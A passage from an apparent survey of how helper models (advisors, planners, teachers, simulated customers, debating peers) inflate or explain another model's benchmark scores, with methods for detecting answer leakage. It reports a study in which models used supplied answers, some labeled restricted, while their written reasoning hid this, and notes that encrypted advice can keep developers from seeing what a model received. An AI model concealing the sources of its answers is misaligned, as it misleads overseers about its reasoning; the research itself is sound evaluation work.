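In a smaller test, an advisor also improved Haiku's results, but the pair cost more than Sonnet alone and got fewer answers right. *Cost Optimization on the Claude API* (Lehrburger, 2026) had agents decide ten invented car-insurance claims, usually twice per configuration. Haiku alone got 7 and then 4 right, Haiku with an Opus advisor got 9 and 7, and Opus alone got all 10 every time. Sonnet alone, at medium effort, also got all 10 both times, for about 5 cents per claim, compared with 10 to 13 cents for Haiku and its advisor. At low effort, Sonnet got 9 and 8 alone, and 8 both times with an advisor. Ten claims are too few to rank configurations with similar scores, but the results show why the comparison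 should include models working alone.

### What an auditor can see

The advisor tool's main token count covers only the executor, but an auditor can see from a separate itemized list which model gave advice, when, and how much it wrote. In the example in Anthropic's documentation, the executor wrote 531 tokens, 89 before the advice and 442 after it. The list shows that the advisor wrote 1,612, about three times as many.

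The developer may not be able to read the advice. Advice from Opus 4.8 arrives as ordinary text, but advice from Opus 5.5 arrives as an encrypted block. The developer sends this block back unchanged with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it and places the advice in the executor's prompt.

In another example from the documentation, a user asks for a program that shares work among several processes. The advice, which is readable in this case, recommends "a channel-based coordination pattern". The executor then tells the user that it is using this pattern and explains why. If the advice were encrypted, an auditor would see that the executor consulted the advisor and then proposed the pattern, but not which model thought of it.

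The token count doesn't show whether the advice contained the answer, because a short answer fits easily into a 500-token note. An auditor can switch the advisor off and measure how much performance drops, or use Opus 4.8 as the advisor and read its advice, though Opus 5.5 might have written something different. Someone who needs to inspect or alter every message could build an advisor as an ordinary tool, but they would then be testing a slightly different system.

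### AdviSD and the origin of the placebo message

Even readable advice may have no effect, because the executor may ignore it or may have been about to do the same thing anyway. *ADVISD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method for training advisors that is intended to identify which advice has an effect.

One example is an executor that searches reliably for flights but sometimes guesses the passenger's identification number when booking. After a failed booking, a reviewing model might suggest telling the executor to look up the number and giving it more detailed search instructions. Both suggestions are sensible, but only the first would change the outcome. Training the advisor to give the second can still do harm, because the same weights produce all of its messages.

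A simplified mathematical model shows how. Suppose the advisor chooses between a useful message and a useless one. Corrections from situations where advice matters teach it to choose the useful message 80% of the time, while corrections from those where advice makes no difference teach it to choose each message half the time. In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, these targets are ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and 0. Without any other reward, learning settles at the average of these targets, weighted by how often each kind of correction appears. If the two kinds are equally common at that point, the average is 0.69 and the advisor chooses the useful message 67% of the time. If only a quarter of the corrections are of the second kind, it does so 74% of the time.

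AdviSD therefore tries to filter the corrections. It takes the executor's recorded response and has the advisor model estimate the probability of every token in it twice, once with the advice in the prompt and once without. The score is the average difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

*c* = average over tokens of [log *p*(token | with advice) − log *p*(token | without advice)]

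If each token has a probability of 0.8 with the advice and 0.5 without it, *c* is ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. The method needs no new response from the executor and no access to the executor's own probabilities.

Almost any added text will change the probabilities a little, so Agrawal and colleagues needed a threshold. They replaced the real advice with advice written for another task, matching its length and the stage of the work where possible, and calculated the score again. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the absolute values of these scores, which was about 0.41 in one run. AdviSD keeps a correction if the original advice changed the score by more than the threshold. It also keeps corrections for when the advisor should have spoken but stayed silent, since these have no advice to score.

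This substitution is the origin of the *placebo message*, a message written for a different task that replaces the helper's message and has the same form. In medicine, a placebo lets researchers separate a drug's effect from the effect of receiving treatment. Similarly, advice for the wrong task shows how much of a change comes from having any advice in the prompt.

AdviSD uses the substitution only to calculate scores and never sends the irrelevant advice to the executor. Agrawal and colleagues therefore caution that a large score shows a change in the advisor's prediction, not in the executor's behavior. The executor had also seen the real advice when it produced the recorded response. To measure the effect on behavior, an experimenter would have to send the irrelevant advice to the executor and let it act.

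The filter nevertheless improved training. These are the percentages of tasks completed on BFCL-v3, a benchmark of conversations that require software tools:

| Advisor | Gemini 3.7 Flash as executor | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 54.9 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 56.1 | 54.2 |
| Another copy of the executor's model | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on rewards only | 61.4 | 58.9 |
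| Qwen3-8B trained on rewards and randomly chosen corrections | 62.9 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-8B trained with AdviSD | 67.8 | 63.1 |

Choosing corrections by score beat choosing a matched number at random by 4.9 points with Gemini and 2.5 with Claude, so the score does help select useful corrections. In the third row, a second copy of Claude with no additional training raised Claude's score by 5.5 points. Some of an advisor's benefit can therefore come from a second look at the problem, even when the advisor has no knowledge that the executor lacks. Agrawal and colleagues don't report how well Qwen3-8B completes the tasks by itself.

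An advisor's guidance can specify the whole action. In one example, a user asks for a flight within a set budget and says that the travel class is flexible. Without an advisor, Gemini asks which class the user wants and never books. The trained advisor writes out the complete booking instruction, with the date, airports, payment card and economy class. Gemini turns it into a tool call with the same values, and the booking succeeds. The details were already in the conversation, but the advisor decided that Gemini should book now and put them into an instruction.

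This example comes from a selected sample of only 16 tasks and doesn't show how often such advice occurs. The advised system passed 15 of the tasks, and Gemini alone passed 14.

A complete booking instruction would probably get a high AdviSD score because it makes the executor's next words easy to predict, but a good hint that changed the executor's plan could also get a high score. A placebo test wouldn't distinguish the two cases, since it would replace either one with advice from another task. It would show that the content of the message mattered, but someone would still have to read the message to find out whether it contained the solution.

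## Plans, hints and reasoning traces that contain the answer

Deciding whether a message contains the solution takes more than looking for the answer in it. Suppose a baker makes 12 trays of 15 rolls, sells two thirds of the rolls and packs the rest in bags of four. How many bags does she fill? She makes 180 rolls, has 60 left and fills 15 bags. A helper could give this solution away to different degrees:

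| What the message contains | Example | What the credited model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | "She fills 15 bags." | Copy the number |
| An equivalent expression | "The number of bags is 180 ÷ 3 ÷ 4." | Do the arithmetic |
| A decisive intermediate result | "After the sale, 60 rolls are left." | See that it should divide by 4, and do so |
| A method | "Find the total, subtract the share she sold, and divide the rest by the bag size." | Carry out a few routine calculations |

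How much each message helps depends on which errors the model tends to make. The expression is as good as the answer for a model that calculates reliably but misinterprets problems. The intermediate result would help more than the expression if the model interprets the problem correctly but makes arithmetic mistakes.

### How researchers detect leakage

The simplest detector is *string matching*, which searches the message for the correct answer. It would catch "She fills 15 bags" but miss "fifteen", the expression, the intermediate result and the method. It also raises false alarms. In the baker's problem, 15 is also the number of rolls on a tray, so a plan that only repeats this fact would match. St Sauver (2026), in *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, searched 1,319 plans for school mathematics problems and found the correct number in 297 of them, but in 85 of those the problem already contained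 that number.

A program can also look for phrases that usually introduce an answer, such as "therefore". In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) built a detector of this kind and checked it on 100 sentences they had labeled by hand. When it flagged a sentence, it was right 92% of the time, but it missed about a quarter of the sentences that stated the answer.

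A *model judge* that is given the correct answer can recognize it in different words. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a judge the answer and a *reasoning trace*, the text that a model writes while working on a problem, and had it mark where the complete answer first appeared. The judge's results matched theirs in all 100 cases they checked by hand. But they had instructed it to ignore hints, partial results and anything it would have to infer, so it would not have flagged "60 rolls are left". A judge with looser instructions would catch more, but having the answer might also lead it to read that answer into a vague hint.

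Researchers can also cut a trace just before the answer first appears and give another model only the earlier part. If that model still succeeds, it can't have copied a stated answer. The earlier part may contain most of the solution, however. One problem that Cheng and colleagues used comes from AIME, a mathematics contest for school students. It asks how many triples of non-negative whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 300 and also satisfy a second, more complicated equation. One partial trace had already reduced the second equation to

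100(*ab* + *bc* + *ca*) − *abc* = 2,000,000.

Because the numbers add up to 300, this is the same as (100 − *a*)(100 − *b*)(100 − *c*) = 0. So at least one of the numbers must be 100, and only some counting remains. The partial trace had not yet stated the answer, which is 601.

Finally, *rescoring* leaves out every case in which a detector found a leak and recalculates the score from the rest. It requires no new runs, but the detector's mistakes affect the new score, and the removed cases may be easier or harder than the others. For example, a planner is more likely to reach the answer within a short plan if the problem is easy, and the credited model might have solved that problem without the leak.

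### Plans for a diffusion model

St Sauver used string matching and rescoring to test whether plans worked by leaking answers. The credited model was LLaDA-8B, a *diffusion language model*. Unlike most language models, which write from left to right, it starts with a blank answer and fills in words throughout it over many passes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a plan of up to 100 tokens for each problem, and LLaDA read both the problem and the plan. With these plans, LLaDA's score on GSM8K, the set of 1,319 school problems, rose from 75.6% to 87.2%.

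Sonnet was not given the correct answers, but it could work some of them out. In 212 cases, the plan contained the correct number but the problem didn't. LLaDA solved 88.7% of these problems, compared with 80.1% of those whose plans did not contain the number. This 8.6-point difference applies to 16% of the problems, so it adds about 1.4 points to the overall score. St Sauver concludes that literal leakage accounts for at most 1.4 of the 11.6 points.

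This figure is an estimate, not a strict maximum, because it assumes that LLaDA would have solved 80.1% of the 212 problems if their plans had not contained the number. The percentages also come from runs in which LLaDA had less room to write. In those runs, it scored 69.0% without plans and 82.0% with them. If it would have solved only 69.0% of the 212 problems without the leaked number, leakage would account for 3.2 points of that 13-point gain, and most of the gain would still need another explanation.

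St Sauver also varied the plans and the planner:

| What LLaDA received with the problem | Score on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5's plan | 87.2% |
| A plan from Sonnet 4.5 with no numbers | 85.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's plan | 82.3% |
| A real plan in scrambled order | 80.0% |
| Random tokens | 78.2% |
| Nothing | 75.6% |
| LLaDA's own plan | 74.9% |
| A real plan with altered numbers | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B's plan | 74.0% |
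| A plan for a different problem | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B's plan | 68.8% |
| A plan with a plausible but wrong method | 59.3% |

The plan for a different problem is a placebo message. It lowered the score by 4.6 points, so not just any plan would help LLaDA. But a plan for the wrong problem can mislead the model, so this placebo was not neutral. In the same set of runs, the real plan scored 86.9%, 8.7 points better than random tokens and 15.9 points better than the placebo, so using the placebo as the control nearly doubles the plan's apparent value.

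LLaDA's own plans made no measurable difference, so the extra step of writing a plan does not explain the gain. Weak planners lowered the score. Llama 3.1 8B solves 82.0% of these problems by itself, more than LLaDA does, yet LLaDA did slightly worse with Llama's plans than with none. A model that solves problems well can evidently still write unhelpful plans.

Altering the numbers in the plans lowered LLaDA's score by 12.4 points compared with the intact plans, which eliminated the whole gain from planning. St Sauver still describes LLaDA as robust to wrong numbers, because plans with altered numbers scored only 1.1 points below no plan. Correct numbers were hardly necessary, since plans without numbers still raised the score by 10.1 points.

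The plans without numbers also show that a plan can contain a lot of reasoning without containing the answer. St Sauver's example is "Calculate daily production, subtract consumed, find remaining". A detector that looks for the answer wouldn't flag this plan, but the plan sets out every step and leaves LLaDA only the arithmetic. St Sauver classified 169 of LLaDA's failures by hand, and in 100 of them the plan was right but LLaDA made a calculation error. Plans also raised LLaDA's score on a set of programming problems from 37.2% to 50.0%. St Sauver attributes this to the plan naming a suitable algorithm, which LLaDA then wrote out as code.

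The low leakage estimate makes copying an unlikely explanation for most of the gain. Even so, Sonnet, rather than LLaDA, probably did most of the reasoning needed to solve the additional problems.

A plan can't make up for everything the executor lacks. On the much harder AIME problems from 2024, Sonnet's plans raised LLaDA's score from zero to one problem out of 30 (3.3%). Short suggestions can also help on hard problems when the executor is stronger. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026), a trained advisor raised a larger model's success rate within 128 attempts from 19.0% to 39.2%.

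### Reasoning traces passed between models

A full reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens and usually states the answer somewhere, so a model that receives one rarely needs to solve the problem itself. Cheng and colleagues studied when such traces become useful. Three models wrote traces, and four weaker models received the first tenth of each, then the first two tenths, and so on. At each length, the receiving model tried the problem both when it had to answer immediately and when it could continue the reasoning first.

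When given complete traces, the receivers nearly matched the models that wrote the traces, with an average gap of 0.17 points on AIME. Without help, the writers solved between 70% and 84% of the problems, while one receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 15.6%. A results table that listed the scores achieved with traces under the receivers' names would appear to show a large improvement.

When receivers had to answer AIME problems immediately, most of their success came from copying, since 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the trace had stated the answer. When they could continue the reasoning, 88.1% came before that point. That figure seems to include problems the receivers could have solved without any trace, so Cheng and colleagues also looked at 494 cases where the receiver had failed without a trace but succeeded with a partial one that did not yet state the answer.

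A model judge classified 235 of these partial traces as mainly supplying an approach, 234 as containing concrete progress, such as the reduced equation for *a*, *b* and *c*, and 25 as mixed or unclear. Cheng and colleagues checked 50 of these classifications and agreed with 42. The receivers did some reasoning of their own in every case, but in about half of the cases the writer had already done part of the derivation.

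Other kinds of problem gave different results. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, 64.4% of first correct answers came before the answer appeared in the trace, even when receivers had to answer immediately. This is probably because receivers got many of the answers from their training or by guessing.

Searching a trace only for the complete answer can miss partial answers that help the receiver. ZebraLogic puzzles ask the solver to match people and their attributes to houses, so the solution is a table with many entries. When receivers had to answer at once, 40.1% of their first correct solutions came before the trace had stated the complete table. However, the trace had on average already stated 82.8% of the entries by the time of a first correct solution, so an early solution isn't evidence that the receiver worked independently. Receivers that could continue the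 reasoning reached a correct solution with far fewer entries stated, about 37.7%.

Roytburg and colleagues ranked 12 reasoning models by how much their partial traces helped weaker models. Two small models continued each trace from many points, and their average accuracy was the score for the model that produced the trace. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked second to last, and Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first.

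A model could do well on this measure by stating its answers early. In mathematics traces, the answer first appeared at a median of 87% of the way through, but in about 16% of traces it appeared before the halfway point. Roytburg and colleagues therefore rescored the models without the partial traces that contained the answer. The old and new rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.84, but Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth in mathematics, and its score dropped from 0.600 to 0.431.

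Early answers probably explain part of Kimi's original lead, but they may not explain all of the drop, because rescoring also changed which traces counted at each point. Some models' scores increased, including QwQ-32B's, which rose from 0.528 to 0.554. Removing stated answers should not make problems easier, so the change in which traces counted must also have affected the scores.

Roytburg and colleagues also tested for copying by giving the small models traces that ended in a wrong answer. The small models' accuracy was about 33 points lower than with correct traces. However, they tended to do best with wrong traces from the same models whose correct traces had helped them most. If those models' traces had only been the easiest to copy, their wrong traces should have lowered accuracy the most. The result suggests that the small models were using some of the reasoning and not only the final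 answer.

### Feedback from a teacher model

A teacher model can also give the answer away when it comments on a failed attempt. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) had a student model attempt a problem and a program check its answer. If the answer was wrong, a teacher model commented on the mistake and the student tried again, for up to ten attempts. The teachers had instructions not to reveal the answer.

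Cupiał and colleagues audited many teachers' replies to one student on contest mathematics and Linguini, a set of language puzzles. A model judge received the solution, the student's answer and the teacher's reply, and decided whether the reply leaked confidential information that trivially helped the student. It found leaks in no more than 5% of replies. The rate was lowest when the teachers had not received the answer.

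A low leak rate per reply can still affect many problems. A student that keeps failing gets nine replies. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of containing a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%.

The audit also looked only for fairly obvious leaks. In a separate experiment, giving teachers the correct answers raised accuracy on the language puzzles from 19.5% to 46.3% after ten attempts. Teachers that know the answer may be better at finding the student's mistake, or they may steer the student toward the answer in ways the judge would not count as a leak. The audit can't distinguish these explanations.

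One exchange shows how much a teacher can reveal without stating the answer. The task was a visual puzzle of a type the audit did not cover. The student correctly arranged four copies of a shape in a cross but turned some of them the wrong way. The teacher, gpt-oss-120b, gave the correct rotation for each of the four positions, and the student's next answer was right. String matching would not have flagged the teacher's reply, because it did not include the finished grid. But the main difficulty in these puzzles is discovering the rule, and the teacher supplied the part of the rule that the student had missed.

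The students deserve some of the credit too. The choice of student explained roughly 80% or more of the variation in improvement between pairs, while the choice of teacher explained at most about 13%. Much of the improvement required no teacher at all. On contest mathematics, students gained 20.7 points over ten attempts when the prompt merely told them to revise their answers, compared with 36.9 points with the best teacher for each student. As in the planning experiments, extra guesses help when a checker stops the process at the first correct answer. (Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teachers after seeing the results, which makes the 36.9 somewhat too favorable.)

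### Answers that models use without saying so

Another way to look for leakage is to read the credited model's own explanation and see whether it mentions the help. Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025), in *Unspoken Hints*, tested how reliable such explanations were. They inserted the answer after each question and told the model to write out its reasoning step by step. A second model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. These are GPT-4o's results on 100 AIME problems when the hint was correct:

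| Form of the hint | Correct answers | Replies that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 17.5% | – |
| The answer, labeled as restricted data | 70.8% | 3.1% |
| The answer, attributed to a professor | 47.9% | 4.2% |
| A two-operation expression, attributed to a professor | 25.5% | 14.3% |
| A four-operation expression, attributed to a professor | 24.4% | 13.0% |

The "restricted data" raised GPT-4o's score by 53 points, but GPT-4o acknowledged it in only 3% of its replies. In about half of all replies, then, GPT-4o was correct only because it had been given the answer, and its written reasoning did not mention this. Someone who read only those replies would have credited GPT-4o with solving the problems.

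Acknowledgment also depended on the form of the hint. When the professor's answer was a plain number, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 94.4% of the AIME problems correctly, up from 68.5% without a hint, and never acknowledged the help. When the hint was a two-operation expression, it acknowledged the hint in 78.1% of replies. These figures cover only the roughly 70% of replies that followed the required format. The difference may be because a model can adopt a number without comment but has to work out an expression somewhere, often in its written steps. The models were therefore least likely to mention plain answers, which are the hints that string matching finds most easily.

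The experiment may have discouraged the models from acknowledging hints. The restricted-data hint included a note asking a research assistant to delete the line before prompting the model, so the hint looked like something the model was not supposed to see. The required format also allowed only the reasoning steps and the answer. Neither model is current, and newer ones may acknowledge hints more or less often.

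Still, a plausible derivation is weak evidence that a model found the answer by itself, because GPT-4o produced many such derivations with the answer already in its prompt. A better test is to change the supplied answer and see whether the model's answer changes too, as Chaughule and colleagues did with the risk score in the Bitcoin pipeline.

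## Simulated users that give too much away

In tests of customer-service agents, the model that plays the customer is supposed to give information only when the agent asks for it. If the simulated customer volunteers everything in its first message, it does part of the agent's job.

### Why a language model plays the customer

Most earlier agent benchmarks put the whole request in the first message. Real customers often leave things out, and the agent has to find out what is missing. A recorded conversation can't test this skill, because it contains no answer to a question the original agent never asked. People could play the customer, but every new agent would need a new round of conversations. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses GPT-4 to play the customer in 115 retail and 50 airline tasks.

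The agent gets the company's policy and tools for reading and changing its database. The simulated customer gets private instructions about who it is, what it wants and what it will accept. It sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls. Yao and colleagues wrote the instructions so that each task has only one correct outcome under the policy. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches this outcome and whether the agent's messages contain any figures the customer asked for. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

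Neither check covers the steps the agent took. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still score 1.

### One airline booking

In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, the simulated customer also has a general rule to "disclose information progressively." The paper gives the private instructions for one customer, Sophia Silva, who wants to fly one way from Chicago to Philadelphia on May 26. She wants the same flight she took on May 10, but she doesn't know its number. Kevin Smith, born on April 12, 2001, is to travel with her unless the two seats cost more than $500. She wants no insurance and will pay only with a travel certificate.

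The airline policy in the original τ-bench tells the agent to collect each passenger's name and date of birth, and to ask about insurance. A conversation that follows the rules might go like this (the conversation is invented, but the instructions are real):

1. Sophia asks to book her May 10 flight again for May 26, for herself and Kevin Smith.
2. The agent asks for her user ID, looks up the old reservation to find the flight, and checks the price.
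3. The agent asks for Kevin's date of birth, and Sophia gives it.
4. The agent asks about insurance and payment, gets her confirmation, and books.

Now suppose Sophia's first message also contains her user ID, Kevin's date of birth, and her insurance and payment preferences. The agent still has to find the flight and check the price, but it can skip the third step and most of the fourth. The database ends up the same, so the agent scores 1 either way. An agent that tends to invent missing dates of birth would fail in the first conversation and succeed in the second.

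### The same score with less asking

*UserProxyBench* measured how often simulated customers break their instructions. GPT-5.5 was the agent in 375 telecom, airline, retail and banking tasks, and seven models took turns as the customer. Changing only the customer moved the agent's average score by 15.2 points. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded each customer against a checklist based on its private instructions, with about six items per task. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the customer had failed at least one item.

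The checklists caught 480 cases of early disclosure. In one, the customer opened with a name and phone number before the agent asked for either. In another 134 cases, the customer strayed from its goal, for example by stopping too soon. Straying lowered the agent's success rate by 51.5 points on average. Early disclosure raised the success rate by a median of 3.3 points but lowered it by about 4 points on average.

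The agent's behavior did change. Among successful conversations, it made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the customer disclosed something early. (These are different conversations, not the same ones with and without the leak, so part of the difference may come from which tasks invite leaks.)

The score probably changed so little because GPT-5.5 would usually have asked for the information anyway. A leak changes the result only when the agent would have failed to ask. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two agents each complete 80% of tasks once they have the necessary information, but one asks for it 98% of the time and the other 60%. They score about 78% and 48% with a customer who waits for questions, and both score 80% with one who volunteers everything. The first agent's score barely changes, but the benchmark no longer distinguishes the agent that almost always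 asks from the one that often doesn't. *UserProxyBench* tested only one agent, so leaks may have a larger effect on the scores of agents that are worse at asking.

Developers also use simulated customers to train agents. An agent that receives full reward after the simulated customer leaks information gets less practice at asking questions, but *UserProxyBench* did not train any agents, so it did not measure the consequences.

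Barres and colleagues removed the simulated customer from their telecom tasks. The agent received a written summary of the problem and operated the customer's phone itself. GPT-4.1 then succeeded 18 points more often and o4-mini 25 points more often. Removing a helper usually lowers the score, but this customer was also an obstacle because the agent had to question it and talk it through each repair. The test removed both tasks at once, so it doesn't show how much the agent would gain from a customer who volunteered information but still needed guidance.

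### How simulated customers compare with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. They also gave the same role to 31 language models. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

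The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than real people. 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Zhou and colleagues describe simulation as an "easy mode", in which customers volunteer information, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes and never get properly frustrated.

Volunteering information can't be the whole explanation, though. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, put nearly twice as many identifiers (such as order numbers and email addresses) into each message as people did, yet the agent did worse with it than with people. The same was true of the other three specialized models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions. One of their examples is also ambiguous. Returning an air purifier took three turns with GPT-4o as the customer and eight with a person, but both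 gave their name and ZIP code only when asked, and the person's conversation ran longer partly because an identity check failed.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers can overstate or understate how often an agent succeeds with people. The agent was GPT-4o, and the participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers first ran the retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as the customer, then chose three tasks at each of six success rates, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average on these 18 tasks was 50%. The agent averaged 45.2% with American participants, but the gaps were larger at some of the six success rates. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded 39.0% of the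 time with people.

So a simulated customer can make a task harder as well as easier, but part of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably luck. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of producing five failures in a row, so some of these tasks would probably have looked easier in a second set of simulated runs.

The human results aren't a perfect standard either. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the customer for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Unlike real customers, the participants were playing a part from written instructions, and overlooking one line can make the expected database state impossible to reach. Zhou and colleagues screened out conversations in which the participant had played the role badly, but found another problem with the score, since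 people judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successful.

The agent's success rate also varied by dialect. In the American group, it succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulated customer that matched the results for one dialect's speakers would misrepresent the results for the other's.

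### Making simulated customers less forthcoming

The simplest remedy, telling the simulated customer to hold back information, often fails. Every simulated customer in *UserProxyBench* had the progressive disclosure rule, yet early disclosure was still the most common fault. Zhou and colleagues tried a more detailed prompt with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, instructing the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back after errors.

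| Customer's behavior | People | Standard prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that came in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages proposing a different approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |

The new prompt made the simulated customer less talkative at the start, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. The average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers grew from 18 to 29 points.

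It is more dependable to limit what the model knows. In *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), the simulated user writes its opening message from only the reason for the call and a filtered hint. It can't reveal details it hasn't seen, though it may still answer the first question too fully. A simulated user with less context may also be more likely to invent facts, which is partly why the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes gave theirs extra background in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026).

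Barres and colleagues limited what the simulated customer could do. In their telecom tasks, the customer uses tools to check and change a simulated phone, so it doesn't have to imagine what the phone shows. Human reviewers found customer errors in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40% in retail and 47% in airline. But in *UserProxyBench*, all seven simulated customers followed their instructions least often in telecom. The two audits used different models and standards. A simulated phone also doesn't stop a customer from giving its number too early.

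*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) limits both what the simulated user knows and what it reveals. The user has a goal and usually one hidden fact, such as a new time for a family dinner. It answers direct questions about that fact and declines all others, though it may correct a wrong value the agent mentions. Reviewers found no broken rules in 97 of 100 conversations.

With this user, differences between the agents became visible. GPT-6 Astra got a reply from the user in 96.2% of attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 47.7%. Across all twelve models, 29.5% of attempts ended without a reply. Only 4.7% of those succeeded, compared with 50.5% of the attempts in which the user replied. Failure rates would probably be lower in everyday use, because Yang and colleagues kept only tasks that a reference model had failed without guidance. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports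 a similar weakness. Claude models averaged 46.0 on tasks that depended on a user's known preferences, but 27.4 on tasks where they also had to notice that information was missing and obtain it.

A simulated user can also be too reticent, refusing to answer a reasonable question because of its wording. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) describes a user that reveals a hidden detail when a question matches it in meaning, so asking roughly how much someone wants to spend counts as asking about the budget. Developers can also check for both faults before testing any agent. For *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, two legal experts wrote three questions per case: one that asks for a fact directly, one that asks for it in everyday language, and one that only mentions the legal topic. The simulated client should reveal the fact in response to the first two questions but not the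 third. The experts then removed the fact from the client's instructions and repeated the direct question to see whether the client would admit that it didn't know.

*UserProxyBench* instead scores the customer separately from the agent, by the share of conversations in which the customer passes every item on its checklist. On the telecom tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 94.7% of the time with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, even though Sonnet followed all its instructions in only 47.4% of the conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 73.7%. More expensive models weren't always better customers. Across all four kinds of task, Gemma-31B scored 84.5% at less than 2 cents per conversation, while Sonnet scored 77.8% at about 18 cents.

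This second score has its own errors. In 54 telecom conversations, the customer skipped a required action, and the grading model still passed every item in 23 of them. The score also measures how well the customer follows its instructions, not how realistically it behaves. A caller who opens with a name and phone number breaks the benchmark's rule, but many real callers do the same. A simulated customer who volunteers little is better for testing whether an agent asks good questions, but predicting the agent's success with the public requires testing it with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of agents holds.

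## Several models discussing a question: when the vote produces the gain

A simulated customer exchanges messages with an agent but doesn't have to solve the task itself. In *multi-agent debate*, all the models work on the same question. They answer it independently, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise their own, usually for two to five rounds. The most common answer at the end becomes the group's answer. (The word "debate" also refers to models arguing before a judge, as a way of supervising models stronger than the judge.)

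The procedure combines a vote on several answers with an exchange of messages between the models, and either could raise accuracy. To measure what the messages add, an experimenter has to compare the final vote with a vote taken before any model has read another's answer.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose five models choose between two answers, and each is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

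10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

The vote is right about 84% of the time without any discussion. *Condorcet's jury theorem*, which *Minority Sentinel* (2026) gives as the theoretical basis of majority voting, generalizes this example. If independent voters are each right more than half the time, the accuracy of their vote approaches 100% as their number grows. If they are usually wrong, voting lowers accuracy. For example, five voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a right majority only 32% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority if it is the most common. A sound verifier can pick out a right answer even if only one model gave it.

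Shared errors weaken the effect. Suppose all five models have the same misconception about 20% of the questions and always get them wrong. On the rest, each model is independently right 87.5% of the time, so its overall accuracy is still 70%. The vote is now right 79% of the time, and adding more voters can't raise its accuracy above 80%.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, express the same problem as an effective number of independent answers. If *N* answers are equally reliable and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent answers:

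*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5 between answers, five answers give about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand give less than two would. Copies of one model are especially likely to make the same errors. This may be why taking GPT-4's most common answer out of 15 was barely better than taking a single answer in the planning experiments.

### Discussion compared with a vote

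Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured the two parts separately. They used five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, two small open models, on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense (two benchmarks) and human preferences between replies. They tried three ways of organizing the discussion, and each discussion also ended in a vote. These are the average accuracies:

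| Method | Rounds of discussion | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | – | 72.05% | 62.03% |
| Vote among five answers | 0 | 76.91% | 72.42% |
| Each model reads all the others | 2 | 73.77% | 69.29% |
| | 3 | 71.12% | 67.88% |
| | 5 | 70.50% | 67.61% |
| Each model reads only some of the others | 2 | 73.30% | 69.90% |
| | 3 | 72.18% | 67.91% |
| | 5 | 71.60% | 67.52% |
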